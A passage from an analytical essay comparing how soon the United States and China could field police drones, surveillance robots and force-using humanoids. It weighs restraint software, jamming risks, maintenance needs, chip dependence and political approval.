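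The hardest part still to be developed is software that can restrain a person without seriously injuring them. A robot holding a struggling man must sense how hard he is pushing, keep its balance and keep its weight off his neck and chest. Developers usually train robots on many recordings of a task, but few recordings of arrests include the forces involved. Volunteers could wrestle with a robot in a laboratory, but they would probably not fight as hard as a frightened suspect. The Robot Report cites a warning from the International Federation of Robotics that AI-driven autonomy makes testing and human oversight much more complex. A leader who didn't care about injuries could skip much of this work and use robots that carry tear gas or guns.

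A robot police force also needs communications that outsiders cannot jam or hijack. If a protester jammed the signal, each robot would have to stop or act on its own. American security agencies justified the import ban partly by warning that foreign actors could "remotely commandeer" robots or use them to spy on Americans. In 2025, researchers did find an undocumented remote-access channel in an older Unitree robot dog. Making the robots domestically would remove one source of such flaws, but a plotter inside the government could still take over the fleet.

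The robots would also need maintenance crews. If one technician could look after 20 machines, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the United States would need 17,000 technicians and China 70,000. Early police robots might break down much more often than this assumes and need larger crews. China could probably recruit technicians faster, because its factories already employ many people who repair robots.

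Political approval is a bigger obstacle in the United States than in China, though a president could bypass local approval by giving the robots to a federal agency. China's leaders don't need voters' approval, but they might hesitate to put a million robots under one system that a rival could capture. They could divide control among provinces or agencies, as they do with surveillance, but the force would then be harder to use quickly.

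### Is software or manufacturing easier to catch up on?

The United States leads in frontier AI models, while China leads in manufacturing. China's gap in AI looks easier to close. Its best models trail American ones by well under a year on most general tests, and good control software can be copied to more robots at almost no cost. The United States would have to build every joint and battery, along with the factories that make them, and domestic-content rules push it away from the cheapest suppliers.

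A lead in chatbots may not carry over to robots either. A language model can help a robot understand an order, but learning to grip a wrist requires data from physical machines, and China has far more humanoids producing it. Many of the robots in Counterpoint's count were bought for collecting such data or for research. American laboratories have relied heavily on Chinese robots and may now find them harder to replace.

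The best argument for the United States is that China depends on American chips. China's robot makers use Nvidia's AI chips and software, although they are quickly finding domestic suppliers for their hardware, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. If Washington cut off both the chips inside the robots and the computing power used to train their software, China could fall further behind. American companies could also buy parts from Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose industries are strong in precision machinery. Automated AI research could also widen the American lead in AI to several years. Better AI could then help design factories as well as software, but companies would still have to build those factories and find the materials.

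### Separate answers for drones, surveillance and force

China could equip its police with a very large drone fleet sooner than the United States could. The difference would matter little, though, because the United States could probably make enough drones for domestic policing within a few years.

China is already ahead in fixed surveillance because the state runs its camera networks, while American cameras have thousands of separate owners. China can also put cheap robots with cameras on its streets sooner than the United States can. Watching people requires much less of a robot than using force does, and in the first half of 2026 about 19% of humanoids already went into service and guidance jobs.

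China is also more likely to be first with ground machines that use force, but this is the least certain of the three answers because it depends on software that nobody has demonstrated in public. An American company could develop that software first, and might then equip a small federal unit before China had anything similar. China would probably still be first to equip police across a whole country.

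| Machines | Likelier to be first | Confidence | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | China | High for numbers, moderate for actual police use | American factories deliver hundreds of thousands of reusable drones a year, with few Chinese parts |
| Fixed cameras and mobile robots that only watch | China | High | A federal platform connects most American police cameras, or a federal agency orders thousands of patrol robots |
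| Ground machines that use force | China | Low to moderate | An American robot restrains resisting adults in independent tests, and a factory can make tens of thousands a year |

Police orders would be better evidence than shipment totals of which country leads in machines that use force. If China's police ordered thousands of full-size humanoids and funded repairs and training in restraint, a Chinese lead would be more certain. If Chinese sales kept growing but the robots were mostly used to dance at shows and guide shoppers, China's lead in output would be weak evidence of a lead in policing.
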